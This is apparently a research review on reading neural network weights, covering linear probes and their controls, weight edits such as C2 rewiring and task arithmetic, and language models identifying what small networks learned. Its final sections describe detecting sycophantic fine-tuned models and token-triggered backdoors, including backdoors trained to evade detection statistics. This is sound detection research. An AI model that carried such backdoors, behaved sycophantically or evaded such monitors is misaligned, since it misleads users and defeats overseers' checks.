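Arithmetic provides a clear case of a probe that succeeds without any learning by the network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on the Collatz map, which halves an even number n and turns an odd one into 3n + 1. The transformer reads and writes numbers in base 8. Linear classifiers then tried to recover several quantities from the trained encoder (the part that reads the input), from an untrained encoder, and from the digits themselves in one-hot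 form, with a separate yes-or-no entry for each digit at each position:

| Input to the classifier | Remainder of n divided by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 85.2% |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder depends only on the last digit and on whether the digit before it is odd. For example, 173 is 255 in base 8, so the last digit contributes 5, the odd digit before it contributes 8, and the remainder is 13. Any representation that preserves the digits therefore gives a perfect score. The first digit of the answer can depend on carries across the whole number, and the trained encoder does better on that digit. Classifiers fitted to random labels scored at chance on every representation, so a shuffled-label control alone would have made the perfect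 scores look like evidence of learning.

A decoder that reads weights has to beat a predictor that uses only what the researcher already knows about each training run, such as its settings and the amount of data. For weights, this information is the equivalent of the raw input.

A probe can also detect a related concept instead of the intended one. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined 108 concepts in three language models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. Under a shuffled-label test, 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept counted as decodable. But depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs had directions that were closer together than chance would explain.

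Some of this overlap comes from arithmetic itself. In 23 × 17 = 391, multiplying the last digits gives 21, which determines both the answer's last digit and the carry of 2. A probe for the answer's last digit could succeed by detecting the 21. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed the directions for related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the geometric shape formed by a concept's values, such as a helix, became stronger. It did in 19% of 1,330 cases. They counted the shapes in the other 81% as inherited from related concepts, though that classification depends on which concepts they listed as related.

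The same confusion can arise in weights if, for instance, most networks trained to count the letter a also learned an "odd number" rule. But a researcher who trains the networks can vary the task and the rule independently, which is impossible for 3 × 7 and its last digit because the product determines the digit.

### When a linear decoder fails

Weights can contain information that a linear decoder fails to find. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, trained 10,000 small networks with 91,481 parameters each. Each network learned to tell one of ten image categories, such as churches or parachutes, from the other nine. They used 70% of the networks to fit classifiers that predict the category from the weights. On the remaining networks, logistic regression, which is linear, was right 10% of the time, the same as guessing. Naive Bayes,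 which adds up separate evidence from each weight, was right 72% of the time, and boosted trees 69%.

Kurtenbach and Shamir suggest that naive Bayes did well because weights are largely independent of one another. Another possible reason is that its usual form for continuous data estimates a variance as well as an average for each weight in each category. This lets it use the squares of weights, which may differ between tasks even when the averages do not.

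The 72% result also needs a control for network accuracy. All the networks for tench, a kind of fish, were between 93.2% and 94.9% accurate, and all those for chain saws were between 89.7% and 90.8%. Weight statistics predict accuracy well, so a classifier could separate these two categories by how well training had gone. A baseline that uses only each network's accuracy would measure how much this helps.

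A linear decoder can also fail because it has too few training networks, even when a linear decoder could in principle read the information. Suppose the average weight vectors for two tasks are 4 units apart in 14,000 dimensions, and each weight has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear decoder would be right 97.7% of the time. Estimating the direction from the difference between class averages would give about 91% accuracy with 3,000 training networks, 71% with 300 and 57% with 30. In a test on 100 networks, 57% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

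If the label is a rule that the network follows, the weights must contain it, so a linear decoder can fail only because the information is not linearly decodable or because the decoder did not find it. Facts about training history may be missing from the weights, but one failed decoder is not enough evidence of that.

Planting a known signal in the weights makes a decoder's failure more informative. The researcher adds a small fixed pattern to the weights of a random half of the networks and measures how large the pattern must be for the decoder to detect it. If the decoder misses patterns as large as the changes that training normally makes, its failure on the real label means very little. If it reliably detects much smaller patterns, the real label probably has no linear effect of a similar kind and size.

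## Experiments that edit the weights

A decoder that passes every control on held-out networks may still rely on a fingerprint, a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without producing it. Researchers test for this by editing the weights. Some edits leave the network's function unchanged, while others change the function but preserve many statistics of the weights. Researchers can also move the weights in a direction the decoder has found and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

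### Edits that leave the function unchanged

Reordering hidden units and rescaling ReLU units leave a network's function unchanged, so a decoder that detects the function should give the same output before and after either edit.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, tested this on neural fields, small networks that each store one picture as a function from position to brightness or colour. They trained 480 fields, each with 32 ReLU units and its own random start, on pictures of six shapes, including circles, crosses and rings. They then used several decoders to identify the shape from the weights, a task where guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. On 120 test fields, they reordered the hidden units, multiplied each unit's incoming weights by a random power of two between 1/16 and 16, or did both.

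| Decoder and input | Original | Reordered | Rescaled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw weights | 32.5% | 38.3% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Linear, 28 weight statistics | 96.7% | 96.7% | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| Linear, the same statistics after normalising each unit | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Neural network that ignores unit order | 96.7% | 96.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Linear, the field's output at 81 points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

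Reordering the units did not lower the accuracy of the linear decoder on raw weights. Each field started from its own random weights, so its units were in no particular order, and a reordered field is as typical as the original. Rescaling hurts decoding more because it gives the weights sizes that training would rarely produce. The decoder using statistics had relied on the weights' original sizes, even though rescaling them doesn't change the picture.

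Normalisation solves the problem. It divides each unit's incoming weights by their length and multiplies the outgoing weight by the same number, so all rescaled versions of a field end up with the same weights. With this step, the statistics gave 97.5% accuracy, and rescaling changed none of the predictions.

This decoder never runs the field, and its 28 numbers, which include averages and extremes, do not record which incoming weights belong with which outgoing weight. Shuffling the normalised outgoing weights among the units would change the picture and leave all 28 numbers the same. Stability under function-preserving edits does not show that the decoder works out what the field draws, since a decoder that answers "circle" every time is also perfectly stable. Girish Kumar and Najan point out that a fingerprint that survives such an edit leads to the same correct answer as real computation.

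Giving a decoder everything it needs to compute a function doesn't ensure that it learns to compute it. In a test on fields that store handwritten digits, Cha and colleagues gave a neural network the hidden activations at a set of points, in a standard order and scale, along with the outgoing weights and the output bias. It classified the digit correctly 38.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they first multiplied and added the same numbers to get the field's outputs, so the network had not learned to do this arithmetic itself.

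An unstable decoder depends on details of the weights that don't affect the function, and its accuracy may not show this. Fields with sine activations have a further symmetry, because shifting a unit's bias by a full period leaves the wave unchanged. On 10,000 fields storing CIFAR-10 photographs, such shifts barely affected the accuracy of HiddenProbe, a nonlinear decoder that uses hidden responses (57.8% before and 57.6% after). But 7.3% of its predictions changed, with new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelling out. Shifts of three periods changed 22.0% of predictions and lowered accuracy to 54.4%. A decoder that used only the fields' outputs made the same predictions under all these shifts.

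### Rewiring the last layer

To separate computation from fingerprints, a researcher needs the opposite kind of edit, one that changes the function but preserves the statistics a fingerprint could consist of. Girish Kumar and Najan propose one called C2. It works on any network whose last step is linear:

output = Wh + b

Here h contains the activations of the last hidden layer, and each column of W contains one hidden unit's weights to all the outputs. An ordinary reordering of hidden units moves a unit's incoming weights and its column together. C2 moves only the columns, so each affected unit's activation is multiplied by another unit's outgoing weights.

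For example, suppose two hidden units have activations of 3 and 1, and the rows of W are (2, 0) and (0, 1). With no biases, the outputs are 6 and 1, so the network predicts the first class. Swapping the columns gives rows of (0, 2) and (1, 0). The outputs become 2 and 3, so the network predicts the second class.

The proof that so much stays fixed works like the one for Gram matrices. Reordering the columns replaces W with WP, where P is a permutation matrix, and

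(WP)(WP)ᵀ = WPPᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Permuting the columns of W leaves WWᵀ unchanged, so the singular values and overall size of W stay the same. Each row keeps the same entries in a different order, and the other layers and all biases are unchanged. Any statistic of a single layer that ignores column order therefore keeps its value. The output for a given input changes exactly when W(P − I)h is not zero, which can be checked by running both networks. Some swaps have no effect, such as swapping two units that are never active, so Girish Kumar and Najan check each one.

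A linear decoder that treats all hidden units alike can use only the output biases and certain sums of weights. C2 preserves all of these, so the decoder must give the original and rewired networks exactly the same score, even if the rewired network gets every answer wrong. Decoders for a single Model Tree can give each unit its own coefficients, so their scores may change, but a changed score could just mean that the weights look unusual.

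If a decoder gives the same answer after an edit, whether that is a mistake depends on the label. If someone fine-tunes a network on medical text and then edits its weights, the label "trained on medical text" is still true, but "answers medical questions well" may not be. C2 tests decoders meant to detect what a network does, but most labels in this field describe what it was trained on.

Girish Kumar and Najan argue that even then, a C2 result is informative only if four conditions hold:

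1. A fingerprint has to work on the original networks. A predictor limited to statistics that C2 preserves must beat a constant guess on held-out networks, by at least 10% in their tests on accuracy. Otherwise there is no shortcut for C2 to expose.
2. The edit has to work as intended. Ordinary reordering must leave the outputs the same, and C2 must preserve the statistics and change the target property in most networks.
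3. The change has to be specific to the chosen permutation. If any random swap has much the same effect, a decoder can predict the result without following the new wiring.
4. The researchers have to know which decoder produced the answers. This is an issue for language models behind a commercial interface, which may not reveal which model replied.

They added the specificity condition after seeing the results of one experiment, and it turned out to matter a great deal. None of the natural settings met all the conditions:

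| Networks and target | Does a fingerprint work? | Is the effect specific? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tiny networks, predicted class | No | Yes |
| 60 MNIST networks, accuracy | No | Not tested |
| 60 CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy | Only for familiar activation functions | No |
| 60 CIFAR-10 networks, class of each image | No | Yes |

The two CIFAR-10 rows show the difficulty. Weight statistics predicted accuracy to some extent, as the re-analysis of the same model zoo had found, but so many swaps do similar damage that accuracy after a random swap had a correlation of 0.975 with accuracy after C2. Predictions for individual images are much more specific to C2, since a random swap in a typical network reproduced only 13.8% of the changes C2 caused. But the two shortcuts that Girish Kumar and Najan tried agreed with the original networks on only 22.0% and 21.5% of images, less than the 22.9% from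 always choosing a network's most common class.

This trade-off may be hard to avoid. Statistics that ignore the wiring can predict a coarse property like accuracy, which many kinds of damage reduce in the same way, but a network's answer to a particular image depends on the wiring itself. A better shortcut might exist, since the experiments covered only two.

### A planted shortcut

Girish Kumar and Najan built a population of networks because no natural one was suitable. Each network has four inputs, eight hidden units and three classes. Each hidden unit supports one class, with an outgoing weight between about 1 and 2 to that class and outgoing weights close to zero to the others. The position of the largest of the unit's first three incoming weights determines the class, so anyone who knows this rule can identify the class from the incoming weights alone. For example, a unit with incoming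 weights of (0.2, 0.9, −0.4, 0.5) supports class 2 because the second weight is the largest of the first three. C2 then swaps the columns of two units that support different classes, which breaks the rule.

Two programs predict the networks' answers. The executor runs the network. The fingerprint program calculates the hidden activations, then assigns the votes by the rule instead of using the last layer's actual connections.

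On 24 networks, the fingerprint program predicted 93.5% of the original answers, compared with 57.0% for always choosing the most common class. The executor was necessarily right every time. The rewiring showed that the two programs work differently, which these scores alone might not reveal. On inputs where the rewiring changed the network's answer, the executor always gave the new answer, while the fingerprint program gave it 7.4% of the time and repeated the old one about 92% of the time.

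These numbers come from a replication that Girish Kumar and Najan registered before generating the networks. Their first attempt had failed its own criterion, which required the fingerprint program's share of new answers minus its share of old ones to be −0.90 or lower. The result was −0.872. They realised that this threshold effectively required 95% accuracy on the original networks, which has little to do with telling the programs apart. They recorded the failure, wrote a new criterion and generated new networks.

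So C2 can detect a fingerprint, but the demonstration uses hand-built networks and a program written to rely on that fingerprint. C2 also preserves only the statistics of single layers. In 19 of the 24 tiny networks, the sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights matched better before the rewiring than after it. A decoder could change its answer because of this mismatch rather than because of the new function.

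### Which weights a trained decoder uses

Another approach is to edit the decoder's input one part at a time to find which parts it depends on. *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed in Task-Induced Implicit Neural Representation Weight Spaces?* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system that stores each image in a small sine network and classifies it from that network's weights. Every small network starts from the same learned weights and takes four gradient steps. The decoder, a transformer, is trained together with these starting weights, so classification errors influence how the system stores images. If networks for the same class ever cluster in weight space, they should do so in this system.

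Some versions of the system included a training penalty meant to pull networks for similar images together. On Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the penalty raised the average class consistency of a network's five nearest neighbours from 23.75% to 25.70%, but the decoder's accuracy fell from 61.65% to 59.24%.

The fall in accuracy is better established than the rise in neighbour consistency. The comparison involved 12 versions without the pressure and only four with it, and neighbour consistency varied widely among those four. In a more closely matched set of six versions, each trained with three seeds, accuracy was 3.29 points lower under pressure, while neighbour consistency was 0.35 points lower, practically no difference. The decoder evidently doesn't need tighter clusters, but the pressure may not have reliably produced them.

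Despite the weak clustering, the class of the stored image can be decoded linearly from networks with a common starting point. Guo and colleagues also compressed the weight changes linearly to 128 numbers and fitted a logistic regression, which was right about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The transformer reached about 62% on the same versions.

To find out what the transformer relied on, Guo and colleagues edited its input after the small networks had finished training. Neutralising the bias entries lowered accuracy by 13.5 to 20.3 points across five versions. Doing the same to a weight entry with matched variance changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.3 points. Removing the part of the bias that differs between images lowered accuracy by 12.4 points on average, while removing a learned shift that is the same for every image lowered it by 1.6. But not every control supported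 a special role for the biases. In a comparison designed to test whether only the overall distribution of values mattered, the control edit lowered accuracy by 25.4 points and the bias edit by 19.5.

This is causal evidence about the decoder, not the small networks, because Guo and colleagues changed only the copy of the weights that the decoder received. They did not put the edited biases back into the small networks and redraw the images. An edit can change a decoder's predictions without changing the images, as happened in the sine-network audit when biases were shifted by full periods.

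The transformer may use more than the image. Guo and colleagues trained another classifier on the small networks' outputs at 256 points. Its accuracy stayed between 50.5% and 50.9% across six versions of the system, while the transformer's ranged from 58.6% to 63.2%. Whatever made some versions easier for the transformer did not show up in these outputs. This is only a hint, because 256 points are a sparse sample of an image and the two ranges come from different scoring methods.

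### Moving weights along a decoded direction

A more direct test of the subject network takes the direction that a linear decoder has found, moves the network's weights along it and runs the result. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) does this with a method called weights2weights. The team fine-tuned an image generator on about 65,000 synthetic people, producing one rank-1 LoRA adapter of about 100,000 numbers for each person. They reduced the adapters to 1,000 numbers each with principal component analysis and fitted linear classifiers for facial attributes. Each classifier has a direction n, at right angles to its boundary, along which its score rises fastest. The edit is

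θ_edited = θ + αn

where θ is the adapter's list of numbers and α sets the strength. Running the edited adapter should produce the same person with, say, a beard.

It largely worked on adapters for people who were not in the fitting data. The team compared the edits with two alternatives. One was simply to ask for the attribute in the prompt, and the other was Concept Sliders, which trains a separate adapter for each attribute. They measured how similar the faces before and after the edit were according to a face-recognition network:

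| Attribute | Prompt | Concept Sliders | weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The faces stayed similar even though the edits were strong enough to notice. On a measure of how well the images matched a description of the attribute, weights2weights had the highest average for gender and narrow eyes and was about level with Concept Sliders for "chubby". Several edits could also be added together.

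This experiment comes closest, of all those that use linear weight decoders, to showing that a decoded direction is related to behaviour. If the classifiers had found only traces of training that don't affect behaviour, moving the weights along their directions would not have added beards to the faces in the model's images. The directions still capture attributes of the training images, as in the other studies of facial attributes, rather than rules.

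A decoder's direction can also differ from the direction in which training moves the weights. Suppose one weight equals a task signal of +1 or −1 plus noise, and a second weight contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second weight from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the two tasks differ only in the first weight, so editing along (1, −1) would also change the second, which is unrelated to the task and could have a different function. Editing along the difference between the class averages avoids this problem, though that direction usually makes a worse decoder.

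Correlated labels cause a similar problem. If most of the bearded people in the fitting data are men, the direction for "beard" will partly be a direction for "male", and the edit will change both. In the weights2weights experiments, the directions for such pairs became less similar as the number of adapters grew, which should make it easier to edit one attribute without changing the other.

A researcher cannot always predict the effect of an edit from the weights alone. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a small example. A network has two hidden activations, h₁ and h₂. Its score for the target class is h₁ and its score for the rival class is h₂ + 1. Adding (1, −2) to the target's weights changes the target's score to 2h₁ − 2h₂. This corrects an error on a target image with activations (0.75, 0), where the target's score rises from 0.75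 to 1.5 and overtakes the rival's 1. It creates an error on a target image with activations (3, 1.8), where the target's score falls from 3 to 2.4, below the rival's 2.8. Whether the edit helps depends on which images the network receives, so researchers have to run the edited network on images to find out.

### Adding and subtracting whole displacements

Other edits use the entire displacement, or task vector, without a decoder. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) added λτ to a model's weights, where τ is the task vector and λ sets its strength. Adding τ to the pretrained weights with λ = 1 just recreates the fine-tuned model. Subtracting τ is a real test because training never moved the weights in that direction.

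Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-L/14, on each of eight image tasks and subtracted each task vector (the change in weights from fine-tuning) from the pretrained model. Average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Subtracting a random vector with the same size in every layer lowered it only to 60.9%, so the drop depended on the task vector's direction and not just its size. Both edits reduced accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, from 75.5% to 72.9%. They also fine-tuned a language model on toxic comments and subtracted that task vector from the original model, which cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random vector had no effect.

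Adding two task vectors to one model also worked, keeping on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. This fits *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, which treats task vectors as approximate gradient steps, because adding gradient steps approximates training on all the tasks at once.

Some experiments even combined parts of tasks. To improve recognition of sketched lions, for instance, one could compute

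τ(sketched lion) = τ(sketched dog) + τ(real lion) − τ(real dog)

In tests with larger groups of classes, such combinations improved accuracy on the missing group by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the pretrained model, about as much as collecting 100 labelled examples would. Style and subject thus have partly additive effects on the weights. A test of rule structure needs similar held-out combinations, but the parts combined here, style and subject, describe images.

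Task arithmetic is good evidence that displacements contain what changes the behaviour. It says little about any particular decoder, because a displacement contains everything that training changed, fingerprints included. To test a decoder with coefficients a, a researcher could remove just the part of τ that the decoder can detect:

τ′ = τ − (a·τ / a·a) a

Since a·τ′ is zero, the decoder gives every model edited this way the same score as the pretrained model. If the edited models still perform their tasks as well as before, the decoder was relying on a component the models don't need for those tasks. If they fail, the researcher should check that removing an equally large component in a random direction does less harm.

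That random control matters because a large edit in any direction can do harm. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) applied task vectors to models that operate robots. Subtracting a task's vector from a model that already had the skill reduced success on that task to 0% and left success on a control task at 100%. A random edit of the same size lowered success on the target task by about 25%. Adding the vector a second time did not help and left success at 50%.

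The starting model also mattered. Adding one task vector to the base model produced 95% success on its task, but adding a scaled-down average of two vectors produced 0% on both tasks. Adding the same average to the already trained model produced 90% and 100%. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that task arithmetic depends on linear mode connectivity, which means that performance stays high along the straight line between the weights of two models. Models with a common pretrained ancestor often have this property, which helps explain why weight changes transplanted into a separately pretrained model had no effect.

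### Recovering a forgotten task

If a task had a fixed direction in weight space, moving the weights along that direction should restore the task after a model has forgotten it. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested a looser version of this idea that allows each task a small set of directions instead of one. They trained LoRA adapters for two small language models on pairs of tasks, such as reversing and sorting digits, then continued training on one task until the model became bad at the other. They then trained on both tasks again for 50 steps and recorded the resulting change in the weights.

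For comparison, they calculated the gradient of the forgotten task's loss on many batches of examples and found the few directions along which these gradients varied most. They call the span of these directions the task plane, though it can have more than two dimensions. The table shows how much of the recovery displacement's squared length lies in each plane, averaged over six runs. It also shows how much accuracy improved when they repeated the recovery with the weights moving only within that plane.

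| Permitted directions | Share of recovery displacement | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 6.0 points |
| Task plane after forgetting | 15% | 5.2 points |
| Task plane before forgetting | 2% | 0.9 points |
| First ten recovery steps | 75% | 1.2 points |

Most of the recovery took place outside the task plane, whether Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured the plane before or after forgetting. The directions of the first ten recovery steps captured much more of the weight change, partly because those steps are themselves part of that change.

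This is likely because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Suppose the loss has a second derivative of 1 along one weight and 0.1 along another, and the gradient starts at (1, 1). After one step with a learning rate of 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 0.95). The first component has halved while the second has barely changed, so the next step points in a different direction. In a small transformer that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained from scratch, the overlap between the task plane at the start of recovery and the plane 100 steps later was only 0.12 to 0.17, where 1 means no change.

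The last column of the table shows that training confined to the plane measured after forgetting recovered almost as much accuracy as unrestricted training (a final 9.0% against 9.8%), although that plane contained only 15% of the unrestricted displacement. Both accuracies were low, and in the small transformer confined training did much worse than unrestricted training (10% against 30%). Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko draw no geometric conclusions from the confined runs. They prefer a test with random edits of equal size. In that test, the best edit within the directions of the first ten steps gained 16.5 points, and the best within the task plane gained 2.3.

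The confined runs illustrate that a small part of a displacement can be enough to change behaviour, and a large part may be unnecessary. The size of a decoded component therefore does not show how much it affects behaviour. The drift of the task plane also limits decoders. A direction fitted to models that started from the pretrained weights may identify their tasks perfectly, yet fail to restore one of those tasks in a model whose weights have since moved elsewhere.

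## Language models reading the same kind of weights

A linear decoder learns to label a network "Breakout" from the weights of other labelled networks. A general-purpose language model can also take weights as input, but it usually gets one network and no labelled examples, so any name in its answer has to come from its own knowledge. A correct answer may therefore depend as much on that knowledge as on the weights.

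### Games, shapes and languages

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, printed the weights of small networks as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what each network had learned to do. Four networks played simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra named all four games without tools or a list of candidates. For Breakout, it read 17,253 weights and gave its answer with 99% confidence. It also identified which of three image generators drew circles, which drew squares and which drew triangles, though it sketched the filled shapes as outlines.

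A harder test used three language models that predict text one character at a time, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Astra received only their four middle blocks, without the layers that turn characters into internal states and back. It named the right language in all six attempts and found exactly the right copying heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by looking back to the B after "A B … A".

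Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read the games and shapes directly from the printed numbers but wrote Python programs to analyse the character models. Maier (2026) adds in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's confidence in the languages was only 0.48 to 0.62, with three candidates to choose from.

Astra also had a lot of help with the game networks. Each network takes a 10 by 10 grid with five channels as input, and the prompt included labels for the channels (player, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame). In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) calculated the overall size of the 32 first-layer weights from each cell of each channel and drew the results as heatmaps. In Breakout, the large values for the player form a horizontal line at the bottom,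 where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the large values for moving objects trace the maze. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the four games from these heatmaps.

A less capable language model can also interpret weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave three of the original prompts to a model small enough to run on a laptop, and it named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man.

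### Atari games without a picture

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and removed the grid. The new game networks read the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which have no spatial layout. All four networks had the same 128 inputs and 18 actions, so Claude could not identify the game from their shape.

Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man. The attempts cover only four networks, but random guessing among these four games would get three or more of the networks right only about 5% of the time, and the prompt did not list the games.

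Claude identified Pong and Breakout by finding the bytes with unusually large first-layer weights and matching them to what it recalled about the console's memory. In Breakout, for example, two of these bytes hold the ball's position, according to published annotations. Kundu checked the weight sizes separately and found that Claude had picked out almost exactly the right bytes.

For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude again found the important bytes but did not remember a memory map that fitted them, so it gave wrong answers, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Its average confidence was 0.23 on wrong answers and 0.71 on right ones.

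Reordering the hidden units made little difference, and six of eight answers were correct. Unlike a linear decoder, a language model that reads one network at a time has no coefficients tied to particular positions, and reordering the units does not change the size of a byte's outgoing weights.

Kundu also included ten untrained networks across the experiments, and Claude identified all ten as untrained. In some answers it cited biases of exactly zero or weights within the limits of a standard initialisation method. Claude therefore does not name a task for every set of weights, but telling trained weights from untrained ones is much easier than identifying a task.

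### When the answer hardly depends on the weights

In another experiment, the networks controlled simple physical systems: CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander. Kundu added unused inputs and actions so that all four networks had the same shape. The first version had eight inputs and four actions, which is LunarLander's shape, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. The second had ten inputs and five actions, which matches a less familiar benchmark called simple_adversary. Claude gave that answer in 21 of 28 runs, although none of the networks had trained on it.

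A linear decoder fitted to these networks could not make this mistake, because every network in its population would have the same shape. If it did better than chance on new networks, the information would have to come from their weights.

The weights contained usable clues. In the second version, only seven of the 28 responses were right, and they were the same seven that mentioned unused inputs. One response reasoned that an input that is always zero receives no gradient, so its weights never change. The initialisation had made the inputs' weight vectors perpendicular to one another, so those of the unused inputs should still be exactly perpendicular. Excluding the unused inputs left six, which is the number Acrobot has.

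Claude defaulted to one answer even more clearly with the character models. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, five for each of three languages, so its five correct answers don't show that it could identify the language from the weights.

Claude had estimated how many distinct directions the characters occupy in each model, which roughly indicates how many characters the text uses. The estimates were about 75 to 100 for Python and 26 to 38 for the other two. Python code uses most of the roughly 95 printable characters, so the high estimate was a good clue, but Claude argued that the count was too gradual for source code. A decoder fitted to labelled networks could learn to associate high values with Python without any information about programming.

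Claude did not depend on a default in this way to identify the copying heads. It included the strongest one in all 15 runs, and every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out. It found them by multiplying the heads' weight matrices, without running the models.

Claude's results on the image generators fell in between. It identified the square and triangle generators in four of five attempts each, but it described the circle generator's output as handwritten digits every time. Across all 21 runs on trained generators, including those with reordered units, it answered "digits" 11 times. It did see evidence of curved edges, and in one circle run it answered "digits" after noting that the strongest units seemed to trace a ring.

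### Right groups, wrong names

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated structure from names more directly. Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, was given the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. It correctly identified CIFAR-10 as the training dataset for two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence. In both, the output weights separated the four vehicle classes, at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9, from the six animal classes.

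Ahmed then moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changed neither the network's accuracy nor the relations between its classes. Claude found the new groups correctly but gave the classes their usual CIFAR-10 names, so its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. For example, it called automobile and truck "deer" and "horse". In a separate run on a network with the usual order, Claude had written that "the weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

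Linear decoders can have the same weakness. If every network in the population lists its classes in the standard order, a decoder's coefficients for the output layer will depend on that order. A researcher can prevent this by varying the order across the population, but can't easily change what a language model has learned about CIFAR-10.

Claude made similar errors on networks trained on unfamiliar datasets. It labelled all three networks trained on fast-food photographs as CIFAR-10, and two trained on handwritten Japanese characters as MNIST. A network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had a feature that was most active on trees and favoured the output for trees. Claude correctly linked the feature to green and to that output, but misidentified the output as "frog".

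The weights still affected the answers. With the same prompt and network shape, Claude described the CIFAR-10 networks as classifying photographs and the Japanese ones as classifying greyscale strokes. To support greyscale, it argued that the three colour channels had received identical gradients. If so, the gaps between their weights would stay within the initial limit of 0.385, and they all did. The conclusion was right, but the gaps in two of the fast-food networks also stayed within the limit, even though those networks were trained on colour photographs, because their weights had barely moved.

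When Ahmed scrambled the values within each array of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, but its best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Most of these experiments are single runs, and following 125,000 weights through a network without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The experiments show where the names Claude gave came from under these conditions, but they do not show that the weights lack the information.

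### Telling an honest model from a sycophantic one

In one experiment, the target was a model's behaviour instead of its dataset. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, on questions that came with a suggested answer. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the suggestion. Both saw the same questions in the same order, so they could not be told apart by the questions they were trained on.

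In a similar test by Takehi and colleagues, Astra had failed to identify the sycophantic model from the weights in all four attempts. It succeeded on all three pairs only when it was also given the models' attention patterns. Claude was right in all six attempts from the weights alone. It made two attempts per pair and gave the same answer both times, so this amounts to three correct choices out of three, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening by guessing.

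Claude also had the models' vocabulary and the layer that connects it to their internal states. It used these to calculate how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "B", and chose the model that copied more as the sycophantic one. Claude measured the copying from the weights, but that a sycophantic model would copy more was its own assumption. The assumption suited this experiment well because the sycophantic models had learned to copy labels, while the honest ones were near chance on multiple-choice questions.

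### Training a language model to read weights

Like a linear decoder, a language model can learn to read weights from a population of networks. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

Kabra and colleagues first trained the language model to predict what these networks compute. When it had to compute a whole feedforward block at once, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. The block adds its result to its input h, and a classifier given h but not the block's weights gets 45.1%. The language model had learned to predict from h alone, so training a model on weights does not ensure that it uses them. Accuracy on new networks reached 99% after the researchers split the calculation into smaller steps and combined the results with ordinary code.

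They then trained a reader to answer questions about harmless faults, such as units that never activate, using about 4,400 networks. The test was to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular token triggers, which had never appeared in training. The table compares AUROC scores for the trained reader with two hand-made statistics:

| Type of backdoor | Overall size of weights | Attention-based statistic | Trained reader |
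|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trained to evade the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention-based statistic did best on the standard attack but failed on two others, while the trained reader was more consistent. The trained reader probably relies on fingerprints as well. Kabra and colleagues say it detects statistical correlates of backdoors instead of the mechanism. Detection across the four attacks was worse when training started from the version that had learned to compute the networks' outputs, with an AUROC of 0.73 instead of 0.81.

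A linear classifier on activations from the early layers of the reader, a language model, detected backdoors with an AUROC of 0.88. The reader has already transformed the weights nonlinearly by that point, so this result is not evidence that backdoors are linearly decodable from the weights.

### Which clues a linear decoder could use

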